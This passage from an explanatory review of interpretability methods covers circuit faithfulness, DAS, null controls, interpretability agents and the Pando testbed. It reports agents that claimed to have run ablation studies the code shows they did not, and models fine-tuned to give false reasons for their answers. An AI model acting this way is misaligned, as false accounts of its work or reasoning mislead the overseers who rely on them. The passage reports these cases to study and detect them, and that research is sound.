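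A circuit can also agree closely with the model just by doing the task well. GPT-2 small made only 225 errors on the 26,000 IOI prompts that Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. A circuit that always gave the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1% of those prompts, whatever its mechanism. They also compared the published IOI circuit and three discovered ones with the model, separating the prompts it got right from those it got wrong. Under mean ablation, the four circuits reproduced 97.3–99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. Putting some omitted attention heads back into the published circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on the correct answers by only 0.4 points. Those heads therefore affect what the model does, although leaving them out would hardly change a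 measure of overall agreement.

Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism, and they claim only to have found errors in ranking. They could have checked the mechanism directly for InterpBench, but they do not report in the paper or its appendices how many planted edges the discovered circuits contain. Yin and colleagues did count planted edges for EAP and EAP-IG, but in circuits from other runs, and they did not test those circuits for faithfulness.

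Such a count would also need a suitable reference circuit. InterpBench lists between 9 and 30 edges for each of the ten planted circuits. Geng and colleagues expanded these to between 72 and 587 edges by keeping every outgoing connection of each planted component, which matches how InterpBench runs its circuits. An added edge that leads to a component outside the circuit has no effect on the output, because ablation replaces everything that component passes on. Two circuits can therefore differ in many edges and still compute the same thing, and a rival circuit with one swapped edge may still contain the whole planted mechanism. Testing whether the score favours false mechanisms would require comparing the discovered circuits with InterpBench's original edge lists.

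## Wrong algorithms that pass alignment tests, and controls that catch them

Faithfulness can't show whether an account of what a circuit computes is right. Interchange interventions can test such an account, but only after someone has decided which part of the network holds each variable of the proposed algorithm. Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find those parts. Makelov and colleagues used it to train directions in GPT-2.

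### Distributed alignment search

DAS needs a proposed algorithm and a layer of a network whose weights stay fixed. An alignment map $\phi$ converts the layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates, and its inverse $\phi^{-1}$ converts them back. The researcher reserves some of the new coordinates for each variable in the algorithm. In the earlier addition example, two coordinates might represent the carry.

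To intervene on a variable $V$, one converts the activations from both inputs, overwrites the coordinates reserved for $V$ and converts back:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}})\ \text{with the coordinates for } V \text{ taken from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

The rest of the network then runs on $h_{\text{patched}}$. Making the matching swap in the algorithm gives the answer $y$ that the network should output. Gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ to minimize $-\log p(y)$ over many swaps, and the final score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs of inputs. If $\phi$ is a rotation and $V$ has one coordinate, this is patching along a single direction, as in the three-unit network.

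Training pushes $\phi$ towards making the hypothesis succeed, so a high IIA can mean either that the network contains the algorithm or that $\phi$ and the later layers can together imitate it.

### Listing every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search exhaustively, without training a map. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

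They first looked for circuits, then for interpretations of each circuit. A circuit passed if it still gave the right output for every input after they deleted the rest of the network. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron in the circuit. It passed if a threshold could split each neuron's activations into the zeros and ones that its gate should produce. In this one network, 85 circuits passed, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

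They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and trying every way of assigning their variables to neurons. They found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. (They counted only assignments that no other perfect assignment made redundant.)

In a second XOR network of the same size, one circuit has four hidden neurons and 24 valid interpretations, some of which are incompatible. In two of these, the first layer computes $a$ = NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and $b$ = NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0), and the second layer computes $c$ = "$a$ implies $b$" and $d$ = "$a$ or $b$". The two differ only in the last step, where the output is "not $c$" in one interpretation, which doesn't use $d$, and "$d$ and not $c$" in the other.

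| Inputs | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | not $c$ | $d$ and not $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The explanations disagree only when $c$ and $d$ are both 0, which never happens on an ordinary input but can happen under an interchange intervention. With a base input of (0, 1), replacing $d$ with its value from (1, 1) should leave the output at 1 under the first explanation and change it to 0 under the second, so at least one explanation must fail. Méloux and colleagues checked interpretations only on ordinary activations, so their largest counts show how weak that check is. Some of the variety also comes from the thresholds. One neuron in this network counts as NAND with a threshold of −0.003 and as NOR with one of 0.321.

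The IIA results are harder to dismiss, although the test was more selective. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four had a perfect assignment in the second network. These four represent two algorithms, each written in two forms that differ only in where the negations are. One algorithm computes "$A$ or $B$, but not both". The other computes the same thing and then combines it with "$A$ or $B$" again, which doesn't change the output. IIA could not distinguish between the two algorithms or identify which of two neurons holds "$A$ or $B$".

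Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks. Among networks with at least one explanation, the median number of explanations rose as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, so spare capacity probably accounts for some of them. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

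### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Eighty-five circuits may implement fewer than 85 mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this objection with experiments on language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixed control set. They ran ACDC three times for each condition on five models from the open Pythia family, which gave 75 circuits.

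The models appear to copy rare and common tokens in the same way, even though the circuits for different bands contained different edges and those for rare tokens were larger. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that the models' internal values were interchangeable between bands.

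Even repeated runs on the same band returned different circuits, so the search itself causes much of the variation. In the hand-built OR gate, for example, ACDC kept only one of two interchangeable heads, and a small change in the inputs could switch which head it keeps.

A method that never detects different mechanisms would have given the same result, so the researchers ran a positive control. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the analysis detected the difference. The analysis could still miss small differences in the Pythia models, where it had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's accuracy advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 0.013–0.026, depending on the model. It also didn't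 look for specialisation by token position or inside components.

This largely resolves the concern about the number of circuits, but it doesn't help with the two readings of $c$ and $d$, which describe the same circuit and differ on what a neuron does.

In the same experiments, keeping every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, instead of only the edges that the search selected, raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Many evaluations, including InterpBench's, keep these extra edges, so a researcher who relies on such an evaluation could confirm a list of edges that fails when tested on its own.

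### A theorem about flexible maps

In Méloux and colleagues' searches, variables had to correspond to neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. They proved that a map with perfect IIA then exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
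- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof essentially turns $\phi$ into a lookup table. Suppose an addition network has two coordinates, the first reserved for the carry. The map gives each input its own code and writes the code into both coordinates, so 17 + 25 becomes $(p, p)$ and 30 + 47 becomes $(q, q)$. The carry coordinate does determine the carry, because the code identifies the input and the carry can be worked out from it. Replacing the carry coordinate of 17 + 25 with that of 30 + 47 gives $(q, p)$, which no input produces. The map can therefore convert $(q, p)$ into any activations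 that make the network answer 32, as the algorithm requires. There are uncountably many activations and only countably many swaps, so the table can have a separate entry for every swap. The network never has to compute a carry.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a map, or that a map learned from examples will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this with invertible neural networks as flexible maps. Given two pairs of vectors, the network under study had to decide whether it was true that both pairs matched or neither did. When the maps were restricted to rotations, the IIA of an algorithm that computes both comparisons dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network holds those variables earlier. With flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the network holds the variables.

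One proposed algorithm failed, though. In it, the network copies the first vector and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A flexible map fit 1,000 swaps with over 99% accuracy but never exceeded 55% on a training set of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that their maps probably lacked the capacity to build the table described in the theorem.

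### Untrained networks as a planted "no"

An untrained network has random weights and does no better at the task than guessing, so an algorithm that always gives the right answer can't describe how the network reaches its answers. If a test confirms such an algorithm in an untrained network, the confirmation is false.

One should still check the network's accuracy first, because Méloux and colleagues found tiny untrained networks that computed a logic gate by luck, and those had several valid explanations too. The claim also has to be about what the network computes. Sutter and colleagues proved that untrained transformers almost surely keep all inputs distinct, so a variable's value may well be recoverable from the activations of a network that doesn't use the variable.

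In the best of five runs on the matching task, the most flexible map reached over 80% IIA in an untrained network, where guessing gives about 50%. Sutter and colleagues tested a proposed algorithm for indirect object identification on untrained Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which records whether the first or the second name appears again. Flexible maps reached near-perfect IIA at every size, so the false claim would have passed any reasonable threshold in all four models.

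The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. A rotation's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and approached perfect only at the end.

Sutter and colleagues removed the false confirmation in this model by using separate sets of names in the training and test sentences. The original sentences were different but shared many names. With separate names, even the flexible map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model it still reached 100%, and a rotation scored reasonably well. The earlier success on the untrained model had apparently depended on familiar names. That can't explain the result on the matching task, where the test used freshly drawn random vectors. There, the map itself may have learned to compare the vectors.

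### What a linear map can and cannot do

The clearest comparison uses networks with planted algorithms. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ each state whether a pair of vectors matches. The formulas "($P$ and $Q$) or ($Q$ and $R$)" and "$Q$ and ($P$ or $R$)" always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each formula by interchange intervention training, then tested both algorithms on both networks. These are the approximate IIA values for the second layer, which held the planted variables:

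| Planted algorithm | Tested algorithm | Rotation | Flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ($P$ and $Q$) or ($Q$ and $R$) | the planted one | 1.00 | near 1.00 |
| ($P$ and $Q$) or ($Q$ and $R$) | $Q$ and ($P$ or $R$) | 0.75 | near 1.00 |
| $Q$ and ($P$ or $R$) | the planted one | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $Q$ and ($P$ or $R$) | ($P$ and $Q$) or ($Q$ and $R$) | 0.65 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the test would reject both wrong algorithms if the map is a rotation but accept both if the map is flexible. Two networks are too few to estimate a rate, but these wrong algorithms are at least near misses. The choice of threshold also matters for the rotation results. Half of the test swaps should change the answer, so a location with no influence would score 0.5. Anyone who treated a score well above 0.5 as confirmation would accept both wrong algorithms.

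A rotation is safer because it only changes the axes used to describe the activations, so it can't compare two vectors or store a table of swaps. In a layer of 16 neurons, it has just 120 adjustable numbers.

This restriction makes sense if networks store variables in linear subspaces, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. Whether they do is an open question. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of non-linear storage, for example of sequences in recurrent networks. Some of their other examples are less of a problem for rotations. For instance, language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a rotation can still isolate the plane containing that circle.

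The IIA of rotations tracked the model's accuracy during training. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear hypothesis seem more plausible to them, but they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Such an argument would be somewhat circular, since it would use the test's results to support one of the test's assumptions. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

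If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a test that allows only rotations could reject the true algorithm. Requiring linearity also doesn't prevent every false confirmation, because the diagonal direction in the three-unit network is linear and passes on every input. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, so researchers still need another way to check the test.

### Null controls

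One control is to run the test on hypotheses known to be empty ("nulls"). *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does this for claims other than DAS alignments and reports the share of nulls that each test accepts, which is the test's false confirmation rate for those nulls.

The first experiment tested linear maps that supposedly translate one model's or layer's activations into another's. The test accepted a map if either of two scores exceeded 0.5: $R^2$, which measures how well the map reconstructs activations on new data, or linear CKA, which measures the overall similarity of the two sets of activations. Adding a random rotation to a correct map ruined it, lowering $R^2$ to about −0.96, but left CKA unchanged. The test accepted 12 of 20 null maps (60%) in Pythia models and 12 of 15 (80%) in ESM-2, a family of protein models.

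These high rates have a lot to do with the rule that either score alone was enough to pass. CKA doesn't depend on the map, so when its value is high, every possible map between the two models passes. An intervention test did much better. The researchers disturbed one model's activations, sent the disturbance through the map into the other model, and compared the effects on the two outputs. In the Pythia models, this test rejected all the nulls and accepted the genuine map in all four setups. But DAS optimises its hypotheses to pass an intervention test, and nobody had done that with these nulls, so the false-positive rate of zero probably doesn't carry over to DAS.

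A second experiment shows what can go wrong even when a test rejects every null. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often label a feature by the text that activates it. Here, the test accepted a label if the labelled token came next more than four times as often as usual when the feature was active. It rejected all 16 nulls, which included random directions and features that were almost never active. (Even if 16 such nulls were a random sample, zero acceptances would be compatible with a true rate of up to 17%.)

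The researchers then removed features with accepted labels from the model and measured whether its predictions of the labelled token worsened more than its other predictions. This happened for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity but different labels. So the labels are informative, but fewer than half passed this test of what the feature does.

The remaining 55% may still be right, because the removal test misses some real effects. In the smaller of the two Pythia models, it detected 90% of directions chosen for their effect on a token. In the larger model, this check often gave the wrong result, so the removal test is hard to trust there. Activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of the labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

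### Scrambled labels

A more demanding null goes through the same fitting procedure as the real hypothesis. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used one to study whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The prompts were multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three language models, the added sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64–68 percentage points. When asked to explain that choice, three of the four models studied mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases.

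We therefore know what caused the answer, but not whether the model uses it again while explaining. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that encodes which option the expert named, then edited the activations along it. In the strongest case, the direction predicted the named option with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Editing along it also affected the explanation's next token more than editing along a random direction with matching geometry, in all three runs. Most readers would probably take these results as confirmation that the model uses the named option while explaining.

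Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels, so that the activations no longer matched the options the expert had named, and fitted a new direction the same way. Edits of similar size along this direction produced 61–76% of the original effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on which option the expert had named. Comparing against the random direction hadn't revealed this, perhaps because fitting tends to select directions the model is sensitive to, whatever the labels.

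A similar control applies when researchers copy activations from one run to another. Activations from any other run may disturb the output, so the effect counts as evidence only if it depends on which option the expert named in the source run. None of the three kinds of evidence Eftekharizadeh examined passed its control in the three main models. This doesn't prove that the explanations ignore the expert, since the model could use the information somewhere else or encode it non-linearly. It also doesn't give a false confirmation rate, because nobody knows which of the rejected claims were false.

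A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size. Changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer. The model might have been responding only to the agreement, and scrambling the labels can't rule this out because the two variables change together.

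## Language-model agents explaining known circuits

Researchers have started to use language-model agents to explain circuits. An agent proposes what a component does, runs an experiment and decides whether the result supports the proposal, so it can itself confirm a wrong explanation. One way to look for these errors is to give an agent a circuit that people have already explained and compare the two explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

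### Published circuits as an answer key

They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits:

| Model | Task | Published groups | Attention heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Entity tracking (which object is in which box) | 4 | 64 | 0 |
| GPT-2 medium | Colored objects | 3 | 27 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object identification (IOI) | 6 | 18 | 0 |
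| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms | 3 | 8 | 0 |

The agent could look at attention patterns, patch activations and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into next-token probabilities. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component before settling on a description. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched each description to one of the groups in the original paper.

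The agent's answers agreed with the published ones fairly often. But Claude did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass, without designing any experiments. The matching criterion is also lenient. In the greater-than circuit, one published group contains all the MLPs and the other contains all the attention heads, so knowing a component's type is enough to place it. A description can also match the right group while getting details wrong. In one run, the agent agreed with the published account that an IOI head finds and promotes the recipient's name, but concluded that the head doesn't carry the name's identity. In the published account, the head copies the name.

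Memorization is a more serious problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it put 16 of the 18 heads in their published groups. GPT-5, the judge, also knew much of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude didn't mention recognizing the task and mostly avoided the published terminology, so its prior knowledge was hard to detect from its reports. For entity tracking, Claude couldn't recall a published circuit, but it guessed an algorithm broadly similar to the published one from one example prompt.

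To check whether the agent used its experimental results, the researchers mixed them with randomly shuffled versions. Accuracy on IOI dropped substantially once the shuffled part made up more than 70% of the mix, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. Its steady accuracy at lower noise levels could come from memory, but the agent could also have recovered the pattern from the noisy results. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the recipient's name, that name still gets about 36% in every prompt at 60% noise. If the shuffling differs between prompts, the misplaced attention moves around, and the agent could work out the true pattern by comparing prompts.

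The published answers may also be wrong. One head in Pythia-160M is labeled a "previous-token head", but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 examples of general text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The original label was for IOI prompts, where the head may behave differently. In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 heads supposedly fetch the correct object. On 500 examples, 28 of these heads attended most to the correct object less than half of the time, and one did so only 2% of the time. For five heads, the logit lens favored a wrong object from the prompt more than half of the time.

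### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They separately swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and those that determine what it writes (OV), and define the distance between two heads as

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

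where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the swap. They then compute a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. These are the scores for different groupings, averaged over runs for the agent:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups |
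|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones in every case, which is some evidence that they capture real similarities. Groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published groups, except for IOI in Pythia-160M, where score and agreement were almost unrelated.

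The score evaluates only the grouping, though, so an agent that sorts the heads perfectly gets the same score even if it describes every group wrongly. Two heads that hardly affect the output will also seem similar whatever they do, because swapping their weights changes little. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the other problems. Counting false explanations still requires components whose roles are known.

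### AgenticInterpBench and HyVE

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, took such components from InterpBench, the transformers trained to contain a known circuit. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 components. They left out IOI because agents might remember it. For every other component, they looked up which variable of the source program it implements, then wrote a short description and chose one of five labels:

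| Label | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarizes several positions, for example as a count | Head | 32 |
| Router | Moves a value from one position to another | Head | 11 |

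Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives the circuit and some input-output examples, but no description of the task. It works on one component at a time. First it plans and runs code to observe the component, and summarizes what it finds. Then it states a hypothesis and plans an intervention to test it. After running the intervention, it must choose "support" or "refute", and its instructions are to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous. A refuted hypothesis goes back into the prompt for the next attempt, up to three hypotheses. The agent sees the five labels only after finishing all components.

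The loop works well on the first MLP of the model that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE found that the MLP's output for "x" differed from its output for other tokens by about 2.65, while the outputs for other tokens differed from each other by at most 0.07. It correctly hypothesized that the MLP detects "x". To test this, it replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another token, and did the reverse. These swaps changed the model's answer by 97% and 99% of the amount expected if the token itself had changed.

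Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judged the descriptions, and the lower of their two scores counted. A description scored 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. Two people rated the validation plans from 0 to 2, and again the lower rating counted.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
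|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Soundness of validation plans (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%) without any experiments. Qwen scores only three percentage points higher.

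Task accuracy doesn't measure mechanistic understanding either. The agent writes its task description from both the examples and its hypotheses, and is instructed to trust the examples if the two conflict. A model that is good at guessing a rule from a few examples can therefore score well even if its account of the components is wrong. The component descriptions are the best evidence of whether an agent understands a mechanism, and the highest average score for them is 0.59. Guessing can raise even these scores, since the average circuit has only two components and a component's role is often easy to infer from the task.

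The soundness ratings cover only 17 components, and the two raters didn't agree very well (a weighted kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But GPT-5.4 also came first when the two judge models rated all the plans, so its lead is probably real. It benefited little from its plans because almost half of its code failed.

### Experiments that skip part of the hypothesis

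The three commercial models' hypotheses were nearly always grounded in their observations, but their validation plans were weaker. On the same 17 components, human annotators rated 16 of each model's hypotheses as fully grounded and one as partly grounded.

In one example, a model flags spam keywords in inputs such as "Hi offer free". Its first MLP checks each token separately and marks the keywords. An agent observed that the MLP was strongly active at all positions and that a few neurons dominated. It then hypothesized that the MLP detects position-specific spam patterns by aggregating features from previous tokens. An MLP can't combine features across tokens itself, although an attention head before it could.

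To test the hypothesis, the agent planned to patch the MLP's output at the spam tokens, replace one neuron's activation with its average, and look for a drop in performance. But performance should also drop if the MLP only recognizes keywords. The experiment tests whether the MLP matters for the task, but the agent would take a positive result as support for the whole hypothesis, including the false part. A better experiment would be to keep "free" in place, change the words before it, and check whether the MLP's output at "free" changes.

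An agent that chose zero ablation might also reject a true hypothesis in InterpBench's spam task, where Gupta and colleagues found that zero-ablating the circuit's own components changed no answers.

The head that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens is a harder case. One agent planned to mean-ablate the head and check whether the effect varied with the fraction. This would show that the head contributes to the answer, but not how. In describing the head, an agent claimed that it attends mainly to the "x" tokens. Khan and colleagues count this claim as a mistake, because the head should attend equally to all tokens so far.

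That is how the source program works, but InterpBench's training doesn't constrain where a head attends, so the trained head may have learned another way to produce the same fraction. Someone would have to look at the head's attention weights to know whether the agent was wrong. The benchmark's reference descriptions are therefore more reliable about which variable a component computes than about how.

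HyVE's instructions at least require an intervention in every validation. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which ran a causal intervention in only 15 of 31 cases. An agent's own report of whether it ran one isn't reliable. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have done ablation studies when the code showed they hadn't.

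### How many supported hypotheses were wrong

Khan and colleagues report how many components ended with a supported hypothesis, but not how many of those hypotheses were false. The description scores imply that some probably were. Claude's descriptions scored 0.58 on average, so at most 58% of them were fully correct. Unless Claude left at least 42% of the components unresolved, it must have accepted some hypotheses that led to vague, incomplete or wrong descriptions. Claude left fewer components unresolved than any other model.

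The missing false confirmation rate could be measured fairly cheaply, because the code and reference descriptions are public and the original runs with the three commercial models cost about $259 in total. One could run HyVE again, save every hypothesis with the agent's decision, and have people who don't see the decisions compare each hypothesis with the reference. The hypotheses that the agent refuted have to be included, because the rate is the share of all the false hypotheses it tested that it confirmed.

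This would measure how often an agent accepts its own mistakes. To compare agents on the same mistakes, one could skip the hypothesis stage and give each agent a prepared false hypothesis, such as the correct role with one detail changed. Either design needs a rule for whether partly correct hypotheses count as false, and the choice could change the rate considerably. The spam hypothesis, for example, is right that the MLP helps detect spam but wrong about how.

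### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using a circuit other researchers had found for adding three numbers ("A+B+C="). The paper describing this circuit came out after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models, so those models are less likely to have memorized it.

They selected ten components and worked out a reference role for each by running their own interventions on 99 sums that the model gets right. Three attention heads each carry one of the numbers (A, B or C) to the final position. Zeroing the head for A lowers accuracy from 100% to 19%, zeroing the head for B lowers it to 37%, and zeroing the head for C lowers it to 75%. The effect for C is smaller because two other heads act as backups. Zeroing the first backup alone lowers accuracy by 2 points, but zeroing it when the main head for C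 is already zeroed lowers accuracy by another 33.

Four of the ten components are included as decoys. They look relevant under the logit lens, but removing any one of them hardly affects accuracy. For example, the output of the last MLP ranks the right answer in its top five for 57% of the sums, but zeroing that MLP lowers accuracy by only one point.

Three people rated the resulting descriptions by majority vote:

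| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best scores for descriptions and task accuracy on the benchmark, but here it got seven of ten components wrong. According to Khan and colleagues, it often treated attention to a position or a logit-lens signal as proof of a causal role. The benchmark gives little opportunity for this mistake, because all of its components belong to the planted circuit. But only four of the ten components here were decoys, so Gemini must also have misdescribed at least three of the six that do matter.

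Validation helped Claude correct its explanation of the second backup head. Claude first hypothesized that this head was a main carrier of C, but rejected the hypothesis when ablating the head did not reduce accuracy. It then proposed that the head was a backup and ablated it together with the other two heads for C. Accuracy dropped, as the new hypothesis predicted.

These ten reference roles are less certain than the ones in the benchmark, because nobody planted them. They come from the same kinds of interventions that the agents used. For instance, the evidence listed for calling the last MLP redundant comes from ablating it alone, a test that would also have made the first backup head for C look redundant.

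## Pando: hidden decision rules with true, missing or false explanations

Khan and colleagues had to work out the roles in Llama-3-8B's addition circuit because nobody had planted it. Researchers can plant a known rule in a language model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Each example usually pairs a prompt with the desired response, and gradient descent adjusts the model's weights until such responses become likely. Fine-tuning can also teach the model to explain its decisions falsely.

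In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to give yes-or-no answers about cars, films or requests to an AI system. Every input has ten fields, five numeric and five with two possible values. Each copy learned its own random decision tree, which checks one field at a time until it reaches an answer. Each tree has a depth of 1 to 4, which is the number of fields checked on every path. Training used 100,000 examples per copy in about 1,000 wordings, and the researchers kept only copies that followed their rule on more than 95% of new inputs.

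The planted rule determines which input fields decide the answer, but not how the network computes it. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the copies store their rules as trees. A false hypothesis in this testbed is therefore wrong about which fields decide the answer, whereas in InterpBench it would be wrong about the model's components.

Some of the rules are also simpler than their depth suggests. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the models and found that a single field reproduced the answers in 10 of the 20 depth-2 trees and 2 of the 20 depth-3 trees. This is unsurprising for random trees. A depth-2 tree has four endpoints of roughly equal size, and two of them must give "yes" to keep the answers balanced. In four of the six ways to choose those two, one field at least approximately determines the answer.

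### A true and a false reason for the same answer

Zhong and colleagues divided the copies into three groups of 240. The first group learned to give only the answer, and the second learned to add the true reason. The third learned to add a reason taken from a second random tree, the distractor, which shares no fields with the true tree.

Their example is a model that answers whether a request involves a policy violation. (The tree is only an illustration, since it would give too unbalanced a mix of answers for the benchmark.)

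| Field | Value | Named in |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight level | Low | True explanation |
| Logging | Off | True explanation |
| Risk estimate | 90/100 | True explanation |
| User authorization | Unauthorized | False explanation |
| Request complexity | 85/100 | False explanation |
| User trust score | 22/100 | False explanation |
| Deployment phase | Deployment | Neither |
| Conversation turns | 12 | Neither |
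| Minutes since last request | 5 | Neither |
| Tool access | Enabled | Neither |

The planted tree first checks the oversight level, which is low, then logging, which is off, then whether the risk estimate is above 70. It is, so the answer is "yes". A model from the second group would give those three facts as its reason. A model from the third group would also answer "yes", but its stated reason would be that the user is unauthorized, the complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50.

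The false explanation describes the input correctly and is wrong only about why the model gave its answer, so comparing it with the input wouldn't expose it. Changing the user's authorization would expose it, because the answer would stay the same. Comparing several explanations might also work. The answers follow one decision tree and the reasons follow another, so a model can give the same reason for a "yes" on one input and a "no" on the next. A model that gave consistent false reasons would be harder to catch.

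### Scoring the recovered rule

For each model, Zhong and colleagues drew 100 test inputs on which the model follows its rule, half with the answer "yes". An agent gets the model's answers to ten of these inputs, chosen at random, and sometimes the output of one interpretability tool on the same ten. GPT-5.1 writes a rule that fits this evidence, and GPT-4.1 uses the rule to predict the model's answers to the other 90 inputs. Held-out accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

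The second score, field F1, compares the fields named in the written rule with the fields that matter. It combines precision $P$ (the share of named fields that matter) and recall $R$ (the share of fields that matter that the rule names):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

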